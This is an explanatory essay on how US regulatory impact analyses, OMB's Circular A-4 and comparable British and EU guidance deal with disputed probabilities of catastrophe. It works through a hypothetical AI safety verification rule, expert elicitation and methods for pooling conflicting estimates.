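# How regulatory impact analyses should handle disputed probabilities of catastrophe

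## How regulators weigh costs and benefits, and where catastrophe fits

A regulatory impact analysis sets out the expected costs and benefits of a government agency's proposed rule and compares the rule with its alternatives. For more than forty years, US agencies have had to write one for most of their largest rules. Most of the harms they consider happen often enough that analysts can count them. For a new truck braking standard, for example, an analyst can look up the yearly number of deaths in truck crashes, estimate how many the standard would prevent, and compare the dollar value of those lives with the cost of the brakes.

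An agency can't look up the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose it is considering a safety rule for the largest AI developers that would cost $1 billion a year and make one such catastrophe somewhat less likely. The agency asks three experts how likely the catastrophe is without the rule, and their answers are 1 in 100,000 a year, 1 in 1,000 a year, and 5% a year. They agree on everything else, including the cost, the number of people who would die, and the percentage by which the rule would reduce the risk. Under either of the lower estimates, the rule's benefits are worth at most a tenth of its cost. Under the highest, they are worth five times its cost. No experiment available to the agency would settle which expert is right, but it still has to publish an analysis.

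### From draft to courtroom

Congress gives an agency power over a subject by statute, and the agency fills in the details with rules, which bind people much as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes a sequence in which the White House reviews a rule before the public sees anything. Agency staff draft the rule and, if it is a big one, an impact analysis. They send both to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in the Executive Office of the President. OIRA reviews the rule and the quality of its cost-benefit analysis, and collects other agencies' views. It normally has 90 days, and it can return a draft with a written explanation.

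The agency then publishes its proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and takes comments from anyone. The comment period usually runs from 30 to 60 days, though it can last 180 or more for a complicated rule. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an agency must base its decision on the record, meaning the comments, data and expert opinion it has gathered, and not on the number of supporters and opponents. It must also answer the major criticisms when it issues the final rule. A scientist who thinks the agency's probability estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand can therefore put that view into the record, and the agency cannot simply ignore it.

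After the comment period, the agency revises its draft and sends the final version through OIRA again before publishing it. A major rule can't take effect until at least 60 days later, which gives Congress time to overturn it by joint resolution. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can throw it out if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required procedure, or acted "arbitrarily or capriciously", which roughly means without adequate reasons.

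### What the analysis must contain

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on rulemaking, does not explicitly require agencies to compare costs with benefits. For most agencies, that duty comes from *Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and every later president has kept. It replaced a 1981 order by President Reagan that told agencies to regulate only where benefits outweighed costs. Clinton's order requires "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs", a softer standard that an agency can meet without showing in dollars that the benefits are larger. The agency may also count benefits that are hard to quantify if they are "nevertheless essential to consider".

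The same order also sets a more definite test. When an agency chooses among alternatives, including not regulating at all, it should take the one with the greatest net benefits unless a statute directs otherwise. The agency must also use the best "reasonably obtainable" information, a standard that poor evidence can meet if nobody could reasonably get better.

How much analysis an agency must do depends on the size of the rule. Every "significant" rule needs some assessment of costs and benefits. If the rule's annual effect on the economy is likely to reach $100 million, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits of the rule and its main alternatives as far as feasible. President Biden raised this threshold to $200 million in 2023, but OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) lists the threshold as $100 million again. OMB's Circular A-4 gives the detailed instructions.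 OMB finished a long revision of the circular in November 2023, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025, so the 2003 text applies again (Robinson, *Guidance Is Not Enough*, 2025). Earlier presidents exempted "independent" agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission, from these requirements. Since February 2025 these agencies have also had to follow the order, under the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025).

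The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) describes the analysis as one of several inputs to a decision. Officials also answer to statutes and to the president's priorities. The analysis has arguably lost weight since then. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, point out that a January 2025 order requires agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one and to find savings larger than the new rule's costs. That test doesn't count the new rule's benefits, so an agency that wanted the billion-dollar AI rule would have to find more than a billion dollars of savings elsewhere, whichever of the three experts was right.

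The same three economists describe a January 2026 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on nitrogen oxide emissions from gas turbines. The agency declined to put numbers on the rule's health benefits, after some thirty years of doing so for such rules. It cited uncertainty about how illness responds to pollutant concentrations, about air quality models, and about the value of avoiding early deaths. As a result, the costs appeared in dollars while the health benefits were discussed only in words. Fraas and colleagues are critics of the policy, but it is hard to dispute their conclusion that health effects become less prominent when they carry no figure. Air pollution is among the better-studied harms that government regulates, so if that degree of uncertainty justifies leaving out its numbers, no estimate for an unprecedented catastrophe would ever be included.

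### Net benefits, expected value and the value of a statistical life

Net benefits are total benefits minus total costs, both in dollars. When the result is positive, economists say that the rule passes a benefit-cost test. Passing means that those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose and still be better off, but a rule can pass even if the losers are never compensated.

A rule against a possible catastrophe has no certain benefit to enter in the sum, so analysts use an expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products. A 1% chance of losing $1 million has an expected value of minus $10,000, although the actual loss will be either $1 million or nothing. Over thousands of similar small risks, the average loss will come close to $10,000, which is much of the method's appeal. A single catastrophe doesn't come with thousands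 of similar cases over which losses could average out.

Agencies use the value of a statistical life to express deaths in dollars. The name misleads people, and EPA staff have proposed replacing it. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. It is the total that many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not an estimate of what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

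Researchers infer the value of a statistical life from surveys and from choices such as taking a dangerous job for extra pay. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures current as of March 2026, gives a value of $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives the Department of Health and Human Services' central value as $14.1 million, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million.

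### The worked example

We can now put numbers on the AI rule from the opening. The rule, the experts and the numbers are all invented, and we chose the numbers to make each method's behaviour easy to check by hand.

A hypothetical verification rule would require the largest AI developers to have their safety measures verified, at a cost C of $1 billion a year. The catastrophe it addresses would kill 100,000 people. At a rounded $10 million per death, the loss L is $1 trillion. Experts dispute the baseline probability p, which is the yearly chance of the catastrophe if the agency issues no rule. The risk-reduction share r, the fraction of that probability the rule removes, is 10% in this example.

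Without the rule, the expected loss each year is p × L. With it, the probability falls to (1 − r) × p, and the expected loss falls in proportion. The difference between the two is the rule's expected benefit, r × p × L, which leaves

Net benefit = r × p × L − C.

At a baseline probability of 1 in 1,000, for instance, the expected loss without the rule is $1 billion a year. The rule costs the same amount, so it would break even only if it removed all of the danger. It removes only a tenth, so the expected benefit is $100 million a year and the net benefit is minus $900 million.

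An agency also has to consider alternatives, in this case a reporting rule that would only require developers to report safety information to the government. It would cost $50 million a year and remove 2% of the baseline probability of catastrophe.

| Baseline probability (p) | Verification rule: expected benefit | Verification rule: net benefit | Reporting rule: expected benefit | Reporting rule: net benefit |
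|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | −$0.999 billion | $0.2 million | −$49.8 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | −$0.9 billion | $20 million | −$30 million |
| 5% | $5 billion | +$4 billion | $1 billion | +$950 million |

The experts who answered 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 differ by a factor of 100, but both would advise the agency to issue neither rule. The expert who answered 5% would advise it to issue the verification rule. The importance of a disagreement therefore depends less on its size than on whether the disputed range includes the probability at which the best option changes. The reporting rule is not the best option under any of the three estimates, but it loses little if the low estimates are right and gains nearly a billion dollars a year if the high one is. An official who trusted none of the three might find that attractive.

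The rounded value of a statistical life is lower than the figures agencies now use, but every net benefit in the table keeps its sign across the whole Health and Human Services range, from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The top of that range is a little over three times the bottom, while the experts' highest probability is 5,000 times their lowest.

The example treats the risk-reduction share, r, as agreed, although nobody has observed a verification regime preventing a catastrophe. Because r and p appear in the formula only as a product, overestimating r tenfold distorts the result exactly as much as overestimating p tenfold. A real agency would probably face a dispute about both.

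Readers who come from AI rather than regulation may misread the word "benefits", which in an impact analysis means the benefits of the rule. Harm from AI that the rule averts therefore counts as a benefit, and good that AI would have done counts as a cost wherever the rule delays or prevents it. If a cancer drug arrives a year late because the model that would have found it was waiting for verification, analysts usually count the delay as a cost of the rule, which would raise C in the example. Robinson prefers to define costs as the resources a rule uses up and benefits as its outcomes, good and bad, so the deaths from the late drug would be subtracted from the benefits. Net benefits are the same under either convention as long as the sign is right, but total costs and total benefits differ, so an agency that wants to compare the benefits of several rules has to use the same convention for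 all of them.

### Four kinds of not knowing

People say "the probability is uncertain" about quite different states of knowledge. Sunstein (2024), a former head of OIRA, distinguishes them in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. Under risk, the analyst can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance of death from some activity. Under bounded uncertainty, the analyst knows only that the probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%. Under deep uncertainty, which Sunstein calls Knightian, the analyst can describe the outcomes but has no probabilities for them. Many writers also use "deep uncertainty" when analysts each have a probability but cannot agree. Under ignorance, the analyst cannot say what the outcomes are.

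The name Knightian comes from the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 that uncertainty is "radically distinct from the familiar notion of Risk", because only risk can be measured. John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* the same year. It dealt partly with the weight of an argument, meaning how much evidence a probability is based on, regardless of its value. Two people can both estimate a probability at 1 in 1,000, one after studying ten thousand cases and the other after a moment's thought. Keynes's better-known statement comes from a 1937 article, though Sunstein dates it to 1921. Keynes wrote of the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead, that "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He contrasted such matters with roulette, and added that people have to act anyway and mostly behave as if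 they had done the calculation.

Sunstein thinks deep uncertainty is real, though some theorists deny it, arguing that anyone who has to choose can be pressed to state a probability. He borrows a reply from the philosopher Jon Elster, who says a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubts that anyone would act on it.

The boundaries between these states are matters of degree. A probability between 1.99% and 2% is effectively risk, and one between 1% and 99% is barely distinguishable from deep uncertainty. A problem can also move from one state to another as evidence comes in. The worked example could involve either bounded or deep uncertainty. The agency faces bounded uncertainty if it has good grounds for thinking that the true probability lies between 1 in 100,000 and 5%, though that range is so wide that the formula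 yields anything from a loss of almost $1 billion a year to a gain of $4 billion. If it has no such grounds, and the three figures are only what three people said when asked, the uncertainty is deep and the endpoints are no more meaningful than the numbers between them.

The example involves no ignorance, because everyone in it knows which catastrophe is at issue and how many people it would kill. An agency writing a real rule for AI would also have to consider harms that nobody has yet described, and it could not assign values to p, r or L for those harms.

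## What the official guidance says about probabilities nobody can pin down

An analyst who has to justify a rule but has three incompatible probabilities would turn first to Circular A-4. OMB wrote the 2003 version, which is now back in force, mostly for hazards whose probabilities can be measured. Its advice on other hazards is scattered across several passages that don't fit together well.

### The 2003 text, passage by passage

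OMB's most demanding instruction is that agencies should present a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for any rule whose economic effects will reach $1 billion a year. This means estimating a probability distribution for the benefits and costs instead of one figure for each. OMB added the requirement in 2003. In the memo introducing the circular, it listed the requirement among the significant changes from earlier guidance and warned agencies that it might return rules whose analyses fell short.

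The verification rule in the worked example costs $1 billion a year, so it needs the formal analysis. Under the two lower estimates of the baseline probability, the reporting rule's costs and benefits are both below $100 million, the threshold at which agencies must quantify them. Under the 5% estimate, its benefits reach $1 billion, and the agency must give OMB a full distribution. The analyst therefore has to take a view of the disputed probability before knowing how thorough the analysis must be.

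An agency that produces a distribution should report its range and a measure of its centre, such as the mean or median. For a disputed catastrophe, the mean and median can support opposite conclusions about a rule. If the agency gave its three experts equal weight, the median probability would be 1 in 1,000, and the verification rule would lose $900 million a year. The mean would be about 1.7%, because the 5% estimate pulls up the average, and the rule would gain about $700 million a year. OMB emphasises expected values, which favours the mean. It also discourages agencies from relying on worst-case or deliberately conservative estimates, because an agency cannot calculate expected net benefits from a worst case alone.

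For rules below $1 billion, the agency can use simpler methods, such as describing the main uncertainties in words or running a sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes an input and recalculates the result. OMB suggests using sensitivity analysis to find "switch points", the values at which net benefits change sign. The table of three probabilities in the worked example is a small sensitivity analysis, with a switch point somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 5%. When plausible assumptions change the sign of the result, OMB wants further analysis to determine which assumption is more appropriate. This is good advice for a disputed fuel price, but the AI agency has no further analysis it could do to determine which expert is right.

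An agency could ask more experts. OMB's circular recommends expert judgment for filling gaps in data and mentions the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own. The analyst can then feed the estimates into a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values for each uncertain input thousands of times and records the spread of results. OMB warns analysts to watch for inputs that move together, but it doesn't tell them how to choose the experts or what to do if the experts still disagree by a factor of 5,000.

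In the passage closest to the agency's problem, OMB concedes that scientific uncertainty is sometimes so large that "you can only present discrete alternative scenarios", without quantifying how likely each one is. The analyst might then show results for a range of plausible scenarios, along with any information that helps readers judge qualitatively which is most likely. OMB's example is an environmental effect for which there are only a few studies, with strongly divergent results. OMB doesn't explain how this concession fits with the formal analysis it requires for billion-dollar rules, so the analyst has to infer that it is an exception. That is the sensible reading, since an agency can't estimate a distribution that nobody knows how to estimate.

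Breakeven analysis appears in a different part of the circular, under benefits that agencies cannot quantify. If such benefits are likely to be important, the agency should work out how small they could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. OMB had in mind benefits without a dollar value, such as an undisturbed view. The method also applies when a benefit's dollar value is known but its probability is not, in which case the analyst sets net benefits to zero and solves for the probability.

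OMB also tells agencies to consider more research before regulating if uncertainty has a large effect on the conclusion, and to treat deferral as an explicit alternative to the rule. An agency that goes ahead should explain why getting more information would cost more than the information is worth, counting any harm to the public from delay. This is difficult to explain in the three-expert dispute, because the value of more research depends on whether it could narrow the dispute at all.

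Finally, agencies should generally assume risk neutrality. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between losing $1 million for certain and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. Under this default, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is as bad as 100 certain deaths. Agencies may assume something else if they explain why.

### Farber's complaint and his proposed wording

The scenario passage drew the most direct criticism. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, objected that it does not tell agencies how to build scenarios or how to use them. In the worked example, an agency could show only the scenarios at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which would make the verification rule look like a waste of money, and the circular would not require it to add the third. If it showed all three, it would have two large losses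 and one much larger gain, but no method for reaching a decision from them.

Farber takes seriously, but rejects, the view that officials should simply use their judgment. One reason is that the scenarios lie so far outside anyone's experience that judgment needs help. The other is tactical, since OIRA's staff think in economic terms and a proposal in those terms is more likely to be adopted.

Farber set out his replacement text in full in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022). Under it, an agency that cannot confidently quantify an outcome's likelihood would have to say so, explain why the outcome matters to the rule, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the outcome by methods that scientists generally accept. It would have to discuss even an unlikely catastrophe, provided the analysis had credible scientific support and did not rest on "pure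 conjecture". The agency should also consult OMB, describe alternative scenarios at a minimum, and justify how it built them. It could then apply one of several formal decision methods, of which Farber favours a weighted average of the best and worst cases. It should also consider anything the governing statute says about uncertainty, such as a duty to leave an adequate margin of safety.

For the verification rule, the agency would write that it has no reliable baseline probability, and that the choice depends on that probability. It would then explain the basis for each expert's figure. This is more useful than a table of the figures alone, because a reader could see whether the 5% came from evidence or a hunch. The weak point is the test of credible science. Nobody has observed the catastrophe, so much of the evidence would be expert argument, analogy and the way models behave in the laboratory.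 An agency that wanted to leave the catastrophe out of its analysis could call all of that conjecture.

### The environmental rule behind the template

Farber took the disclosure wording from the rules for environmental impact statements, which federal agencies have had to write since 1970 for major actions with significant environmental effects. The White House Council on Environmental Quality's 1978 regulations covered cases where important information was missing and was too expensive or impossible to get with existing science. An agency that went ahead anyway had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

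Courts enforced this duty. In 1983 a federal appeals court held, in *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, that the Army Corps of Engineers had to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay, Texas, although the Corps thought such a spill too remote to consider. Agencies objected that someone can always imagine a worse case. In 1986 the Council replaced the duty with the four disclosures that Farber later borrowed. The new rule still covered low-probability catastrophes but required credible scientific evidence for them.

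The Supreme Court approved the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). An appeals court had faulted the Forest Service for deciding to permit a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State without analysing the worst case for the local mule deer. The justices reversed that ruling and held that the environmental statute itself had never required worst-case analysis, so the Council on Environmental Quality was free to drop the requirement. They also accepted the Council's view that the requirement gave too much attention to highly speculative harms.

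In April 2025 the Council removed all of its environmental-review regulations, including the one on incomplete information. The statute remains, and an agency can put a similar duty in its own procedures, but no government-wide regulation now defines a remote catastrophe as reasonably foreseeable. This weakens Farber's practical case for the wording. He chose it because many agencies already used it, courts had interpreted it, and agencies could treat uncertainty the same way when a rule needed both an environmental review and a regulatory impact analysis. Agency staff and judges still have nearly forty years of experience with the wording, but they no longer have a regulation in force to keep that experience current. OMB could still adopt the text, since nothing in it depends on environmental law.

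### What the 2023 revision changed

OMB had a chance to respond when it revised the circular in 2023. The draft was 91 pages long, according to Hay and Xie (2023), who compared it with the old text section by section. In *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) report that the final version that November kept most of the draft's uncertainty section.

For catastrophic risks, the most useful addition in OMB (2023) was the instruction that an agency should not leave out an effect "simply because its estimation is highly uncertain", since even a rough estimate is often more accurate than the zero implied by leaving it out. EPA's 2026 decision to drop the health figures from its turbine rule would have been hard to reconcile with that instruction. OMB also said, however, that analysts should take particular care in interpreting highly speculative effects.

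It also stopped requiring agencies to start from risk neutrality and told them to allow for risk aversion where practicable. Risk aversion is the preference for a certain outcome over a gamble with the same expected value. Analysts account for it using the certainty equivalent, the sum a person would accept in place of an uncertain gain or loss. In OMB's example, owners pay fire insurance premiums higher than their expected claims, so an analyst can use the percentage difference to scale up the benefit of a rule that prevents fires. But nobody sells insurance against an unprecedented catastrophe, and OMB acknowledged that asking people what they would pay to avoid one is unreliable.

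The analyst can instead assume a formula for how much a dollar is worth to people at different levels of wealth. OMB offered a default elasticity of 1.4, meaning that when people's consumption falls by 1%, an extra dollar becomes worth about 1.4% more to them. Suppose the $1 trillion loss in the worked example were lost consumption, spread evenly over a country that consumes $20 trillion a year. With that elasticity, the loss would count for only about 4% more than its dollar value, while the verification rule's benefits at 1 in 1,000 would have to rise tenfold to cover its cost. If a catastrophe destroyed half of all consumption, the markup would be about 60%, which is still small beside a 5,000-fold dispute over probability. The revision dealt with aversion to bad outcomes, but the agency's problem is that it doesn't know the odds. The draft's uncertainty section did not take up the separate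 preference for known odds over unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

Elsewhere, OMB loosened the requirement for formal analysis of billion-dollar rules to "when feasible and appropriate", which removed the tension with the scenario passage. It kept the switch points, so analysts could still calculate the probability at which a rule breaks even. On deferral, the 2003 text emphasizes the value of waiting before making an irreversible investment, while the draft stressed that postponing protection can be especially costly when the harm is irreversible. The final version also encouraged pilot projects and rules that gather data for later reviews, and it told agencies to discuss important unquantified effects in a prominent place.

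The draft left Farber's two complaints largely unaddressed. It kept the scenario passage nearly unchanged, adding a suggestion that analysts describe how likely one scenario is relative to another. It still contained no advice on constructing scenarios or on choosing a policy once the scenarios were written. The uncertainty section did not set out a separate procedure for catastrophes.

### How the revision ended

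The new text applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to the remaining final rules from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which requires ten repeals for each new rule. The order also directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the version of September 17, 2003 (White House, 2025). It was published on February 6 (Federal Register, 2025), and OMB carried out the directive on February 12 in Memorandum M-25-15.

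This is why Robinson dates the revocation to January, when the order was issued, and Febrizio and colleagues date it to February, when OMB acted. February is the better date for legal purposes, because the order only told OMB's director to revoke the circular.

OMB does not appear to have replaced the 2003 text since. The White House list of its memoranda, which runs to June 24, 2026, has no later entry on Circular A-4. The newer guidance is about how quickly agencies can deregulate. *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (National Law Review, 2025) describes an October 2025 memo that set presumptive limits of 28 or 14 days for OIRA's review of deregulatory actions and told agencies to skip public comment when they repeal rules that are unlawful on their face. An agency could therefore get a faster review for repealing the verification rule than for issuing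 it.

### The case for the older text

Some experts on regulation had opposed much of the revision before it took effect, and their reasons were not all political. Dudley (2023), who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, began her comments on the draft by noting how long the existing guidance had lasted. OMB had issued it after public comment and peer review, and administrations of both parties had used it for twenty years. Stable instructions let readers compare analyses written years apart, and they make it harder for a new administration to change the answers by changing the method. Viscusi, who served on OMB's review panel for the 2023 draft, also wanted to change the 2003 text, but OMB made few of the changes he wanted.

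The strongest argument for the 2003 text's approach to uncertainty is that it leaves analysts less room to choose their result. Risk neutrality is a crude assumption, but it is the same for every agency. If an agency can pick its own measure of risk aversion, the choice can matter a good deal for the worst outcomes. For a loss of half of all consumption, setting that measure (an elasticity) at 1 adds 39% to the loss, and setting it at 2 adds 100%. The 2003 text is also firmer about formal analysis of the largest rules, which the newer text made easy for agencies to avoid.

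The scenario passage is equally short on detail in both versions. OMB could add a page on how to build and report scenarios while keeping risk neutrality and the billion-dollar requirement. That addition would probably help with the verification rule more than the argument over risk aversion would.

### Britain and the European Union

The British and European guidance uses many of the same tools. The UK Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public policies and spending, recommends sensitivity analysis, scenarios and Monte Carlo simulation. It also recommends calculating the switch point, which it calls a "switching value", to show how far an input would have to move before the preferred option changed. Estimates also get a standard adjustment for optimism bias, the tendency of officials to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. An analyst applying the same caution to the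 AI rules might start by doubting the 10% risk reduction, because that estimate comes from people who want the rule to work.

In the 2022 edition of the Treasury's guidance, one percentage point of the standard 3.5% discount rate represents the yearly chance of an event so devastating that it eliminates or radically alters the returns from a policy. Including it lowers the value of future benefits because they may never arrive. It doesn't help analysts value a rule that makes such an event less likely, and they would be misusing it if they used it as the baseline probability of one particular AI catastrophe.

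The European Commission's *Better Regulation Toolbox* also covers sensitivity analysis, and its tool on strategic foresight goes further than Circular A-4 by describing how officials can develop scenarios. The larger difference is that EU treaties include the precautionary principle, which the Commission explained in a communication of 2000. Under this principle, officials may act once a scientific evaluation has identified a potentially dangerous effect, even if science cannot yet determine the risk with enough certainty. They must first examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, keep the measures proportionate, and review them as evidence comes in.

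A Commission official could use the principle to justify a provisional verification rule while the three experts still disagreed. OMB's 2003 text also allows this, but its default is to wait, so the US agency would have to explain why it had not. Both regulators would still have to show that $1 billion a year was a reasonable cost, which would require some view of how much weight each expert deserved.

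## Expert estimates that disagree: what they mean and how to combine them

American and European agencies therefore each have to decide how far to trust each of their three experts. Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about whether officials should act on probability estimates like these at all.

### What a stated probability is worth

For Bayesians, a probability is a degree of belief, and people reveal theirs through their choices. Milton Friedman, quoted by Sunstein, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) applies the argument to regulators. Someone invited to a restaurant during a Covid outbreak has to decide whether to go, even if she would refuse to bet on catching the disease. Agencies also have to choose, because doing nothing is a policy.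 If officials shelve the verification rule because nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, the public gets the same protection as if they had been sure the probability was tiny.

Bayesians also have a formal argument, the Dutch book. Suppose a woman would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell her both for $1.20, pay out $1 either way, and keep 20 cents. She is safe from such losses only if her prices obey the laws of probability. The argument assumes that a rational person will always take one side of any bet, which Phillips-Robins acknowledges many critics find far-fetched. Most people who are offered a bet on an outlandish event decline it.

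Knightians accept that anyone will give a probability if pressed, but they doubt that it is a sound basis for action. Elster raised this doubt about a forecast for Norway in the year 3000. Sunstein adds that an observer could infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs still face real uncertainty. Phillips-Robins replies to Elster that policymakers will rely on some estimate anyway, so the solution to a bad estimate is to improve it. He also points out that the same biases affect precautionary rules of thumb as affect estimates.

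In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a choice that shows what divides the two camps. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. You name a colour, draw a ball from either urn, and win $100 if the colours match. Most people don't mind which colour they name, but they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix. No single set of probabilities explains this. Preferring the known urn for red implies that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and preferring it for black implies the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

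A strict Bayesian calls the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urn experiment a mistake, since a person with no reason to favour either colour should treat both urns as even bets. A Knightian thinks people are responding to a real lack of evidence. An agency has to decide whether a 1.7% chance averaged from three wildly different guesses deserves the same treatment as a 1.7% chance taken from crash records. Disliking unknown odds doesn't settle what the agency should do, because it might lead an official to pay extra to shrink an unmeasured hazard or to avoid a rule whose benefits are unmeasured. Working out which requires a formal model of ambiguity aversion.

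The Bayesian argument shows only that officials who must decide have to take a view on whether the baseline probability is above or below the switch point. An agency that declines to issue the verification rule is acting as if the probability were below that point, but every figure from zero up to it would explain the choice equally well. Elster's example also favors the Knightians more than most regulatory problems do, because no decision depends on Norway in the year 3000. When a decision does depend on the probability, an agency can at least try to improve its estimate.

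### Asking experts properly

Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for getting better estimates than experts would give offhand. The analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough that all the experts answer the same question. For the verification rule, the analyst could ask for the chance that AI causes an event killing at least 100,000 people within the next year if the agency issues no rule and other laws stay as they are. The question "How likely is an AI disaster?" would be too vague.

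The analyst then chooses experts by a published procedure, such as counting publications or asking researchers to nominate their peers, and gives them all the same evidence. The analyst also trains them to avoid common errors, especially overconfidence. In the interview, the analyst asks for a range before a central figure, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For an uncertain quantity, the expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, and explains what evidence would change them. The experts may then see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. Finally, the analyst combines the answers or reports them separately, and publishes the reasoning with the numbers.

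The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for giving experts unequal weights. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for the real questions and for calibration questions, whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For a perfectly calibrated expert, about one of 20 true answers will fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th percentile and the median, nine between the median and the 95th percentile, and one above the 95th. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with three true answers below the 5th percentile, three above the 95th and seven in each of the two middle intervals scores about 0.10. An expert with five in each of the four intervals scores about 0.00014.

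Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that nobody can get a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst takes a weighted average of the others' distributions. The method is so severe that, if their ranges were equally narrow, the first expert in the example above would get more than 700 times the weight of the second.

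Calibration questions are useful only if they test the skill that the real estimate requires. An agency can test air-pollution experts by asking them to estimate next month's readings at a monitoring station. It could ask AI experts to predict benchmark scores or the number of serious incidents reported next year, but it has no set of past AI catastrophes on which to test them.

The main regulatory precedent is EPA's 2006 elicitation on fine particles, the microscopic soot and droplets that account for most of the measured benefit of clean-air rules. EPA wanted to know how much adult mortality would fall if average concentrations fell by one microgram per cubic metre. The error margins in published studies covered little more than sampling error and left out doubts such as whether the particles themselves caused the deaths. After a pilot with five experts, EPA's contractor interviewed twelve.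 Ten thought it at least 90% likely that the relationship was causal, while the other two said 70% and 35%. The twelve experts' median estimates of the fall in mortality ranged from about 0.7% to 1.6%.

In the impact analysis for its 2006 particle standard, EPA calculated the benefits separately under each of the twelve experts' estimates and presented them beside results from published studies. Annual benefits ranged from about $9 billion to $76 billion, against costs of about $5.4 billion. Because benefits exceeded costs at both ends of the range, nobody had to decide which expert was right. The AI agency could use the same design, but its experts' answers differ by a factor of 5,000, while the central estimates of EPA's experts differed by a factor of a little over two. The benefits of the AI agency's rule also exceed its costs at only one end of the range.

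### Three ways to pool three estimates

If the AI agency does merge its three estimates, the mean still supports adopting the verification rule and the median still supports rejecting it. The geometric mean, a third common method, also supports rejecting it.

| Pooling method | Pooled probability | Verification rule: net benefit | Reporting rule: net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.7% | +$0.70 billion | +$290 million |
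| Median | 0.1% | −$0.90 billion | −$30 million |
| Geometric mean | 0.079% | −$0.92 billion | −$34 million |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if the agency thinks that one of the experts understands the danger correctly but has no idea which one. Net benefits rise linearly with the probability, so averaging the probabilities gives the same result as averaging the net benefits calculated from each expert's estimate. The drawback is that the highest estimate accounts for nearly all of the mean. If the two lower experts split the remaining weight equally, the verification rule passes once the 5% expert has about 19% of the total weight. Officials can at least sensibly debate whether this expert has a one-in-five chance of being right.

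The median protects an agency against experts who exaggerate to influence the result. With three experts, the median is the middle estimate, so it would still be 0.1% if the highest estimate had been 50%. But this also makes it a poor input for expected values, because a well-founded warning from a minority has no more effect than an exaggerated one.

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three probabilities multiplied together. Logarithmic pooling is similar but averages the logarithms of the odds, which gives 0.081% here. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends it for experts who have read the same evidence and interpret it differently. Its technical advantage is that the agency gets the same figure whether it pools the estimates before or after the experts take in new evidence. Suppose a laboratory result multiplies every expert's odds of catastrophe by ten. With the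 arithmetic mean, the agency gets 14.7% if it pools first and 11.8% if it pools afterwards.

Logarithmic pooling is as sensitive to very low estimates as the arithmetic mean is to high ones. If the most sceptical expert said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean would fall from 0.079% to below 0.004%, while the arithmetic mean would barely move. A single estimate of zero would make the combined estimate zero. This is a serious weakness when estimating the probability of catastrophes, because few people can tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a billion by introspection.

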